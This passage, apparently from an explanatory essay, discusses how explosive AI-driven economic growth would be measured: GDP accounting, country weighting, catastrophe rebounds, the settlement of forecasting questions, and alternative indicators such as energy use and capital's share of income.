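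The number would be very uncertain, though. An economy with few sales has few market prices, so accountants would have to estimate what its machines were worth. If it operated in space or in international waters, countries might not count it in their national figures, and it would then be missing from world GDP, which is their sum. A forecast of measured growth that assumes an isolated AI economy therefore depends partly on accounting rules.

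### An explosion in one country

Measured world growth also depends on how statisticians weight countries. In the table's example, a rich country produces a quarter of world output at market exchange rates and doubles its output every year, while all other countries grow by 3%. One method keeps the exchange rates of a single reference year, as the World Bank does. The other updates the weights every year, and the country's share stays at a quarter because its products keep getting cheaper.

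| Year of the boom | World growth, fixed exchange rates | World growth, updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27% | 27% |
| Second | 41% | 27% |
| Third | 57% | 27% |

The same boom passes the 30% threshold in its second year by one method and never passes it by the other.

At purchasing power parity (PPP), the rich country would have a smaller weight. If its share were 15% instead of 25%, world growth in the first year would be 18%. A poor country would have a larger weight, so a boom there would add more to world growth. Calculating PPP also requires prices for the same goods in different countries, which would be hard to find if only one country had the new products.

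The title of the Metaculus question on peak growth mentions neither PPP nor exchange rates, so forecasters who expect the same boom could give different answers because they assume different currency conversions.

### Rebounds and missing statistics

A question about the fastest single year would also count growth during a rebound from a catastrophe, even if the rebound was gradual. If the world economy lost 60% of its output and took three years to recover, its growth would average 36% a year during the recovery. Forecasts of peak growth should therefore be slightly higher than answers to questions that exclude rebounds, such as Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*.

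Metaculus plans to settle its question on 1 January 2101, before anyone could have compiled GDP for 2100. If growth were still accelerating, 2100 would be the fastest year of the century, and sticking strictly to the settlement date would lower the answer by leaving that year out. A sensible administrator would wait for the data.

Governments might stop compiling GDP after a war or a collapse, or because prices no longer meant much, which would leave no data to settle the question. Trammell pointed out in the Epoch AI interview that if machines did all the work along a product's supply chain, they would keep making it even if everyone on Earth died. Production would then continue, but nobody would be left to determine how fast it had grown.

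This gives forecasters a reason to ignore such futures. A forecaster might give explosive growth a 20% chance and think half of those explosions would end with nobody to settle the question. If every other future produces usable statistics, the question gets settled in 90% of all futures, including 10% with explosive growth. The forecaster would then get the best expected score by answering 11% (10/90), not 20%.

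### Energy, physical output and other checks

Other measurements could show an explosion that GDP missed, but each has gaps of its own.

| Measure | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Rapid growth in heavy industry and computing | Better efficiency, and software that needs little power |
| Output of robots, steel or chips | Factories that multiply | New kinds of product, and whether anyone needs more of the old ones |
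| GDP at fixed old prices | Huge increases in existing goods | People's declining interest in those goods |
| Share of income going to owners of capital | Machines replacing workers | How fast the economy is growing |
| Surveys of what people would pay to keep products | The value of free and new services | Machines that produce only for other machines |

Trammell recommends using energy use to track how quickly civilisation uses up its resources, but he rejects a return to measuring GDP at fixed prices. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at old prices would rise enormously, although people would only have more juice than they could drink.

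Engineers can measure energy without knowing any prices. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* reports that China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year during its industrial boom from 2004 to 2007. If world electricity production grew at twice that rate, it would be strong evidence of an industrial explosion, whatever happened to measured GDP. Slow growth in electricity production would be weaker evidence against an explosion, because output could shift towards services that use little power.

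The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* combines twelve indicators, mostly for the United States. In July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated six as neutral, including the growth of output, productivity and total energy use. Four showed mild evidence of a transformation, including electricity generation and real interest rates.

The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, counted as strong evidence. But both were already rising before the recent AI boom. Because the method compares current values with the trend's level in 2010, a measure can get a high rating just because an old trend continued.

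The Stanford tracker also follows capital's share along a product's whole supply chain, taking into account the wages paid by suppliers and their suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product without any human labour, so tracking it could help detect self-copying factories before they were large enough to affect GDP. For electronics, the share has been flat or falling slightly. In the interview, Trammell put it at about half for semiconductors. The detailed US data appear only every five years, however, so a fast boom could begin and end between releases.
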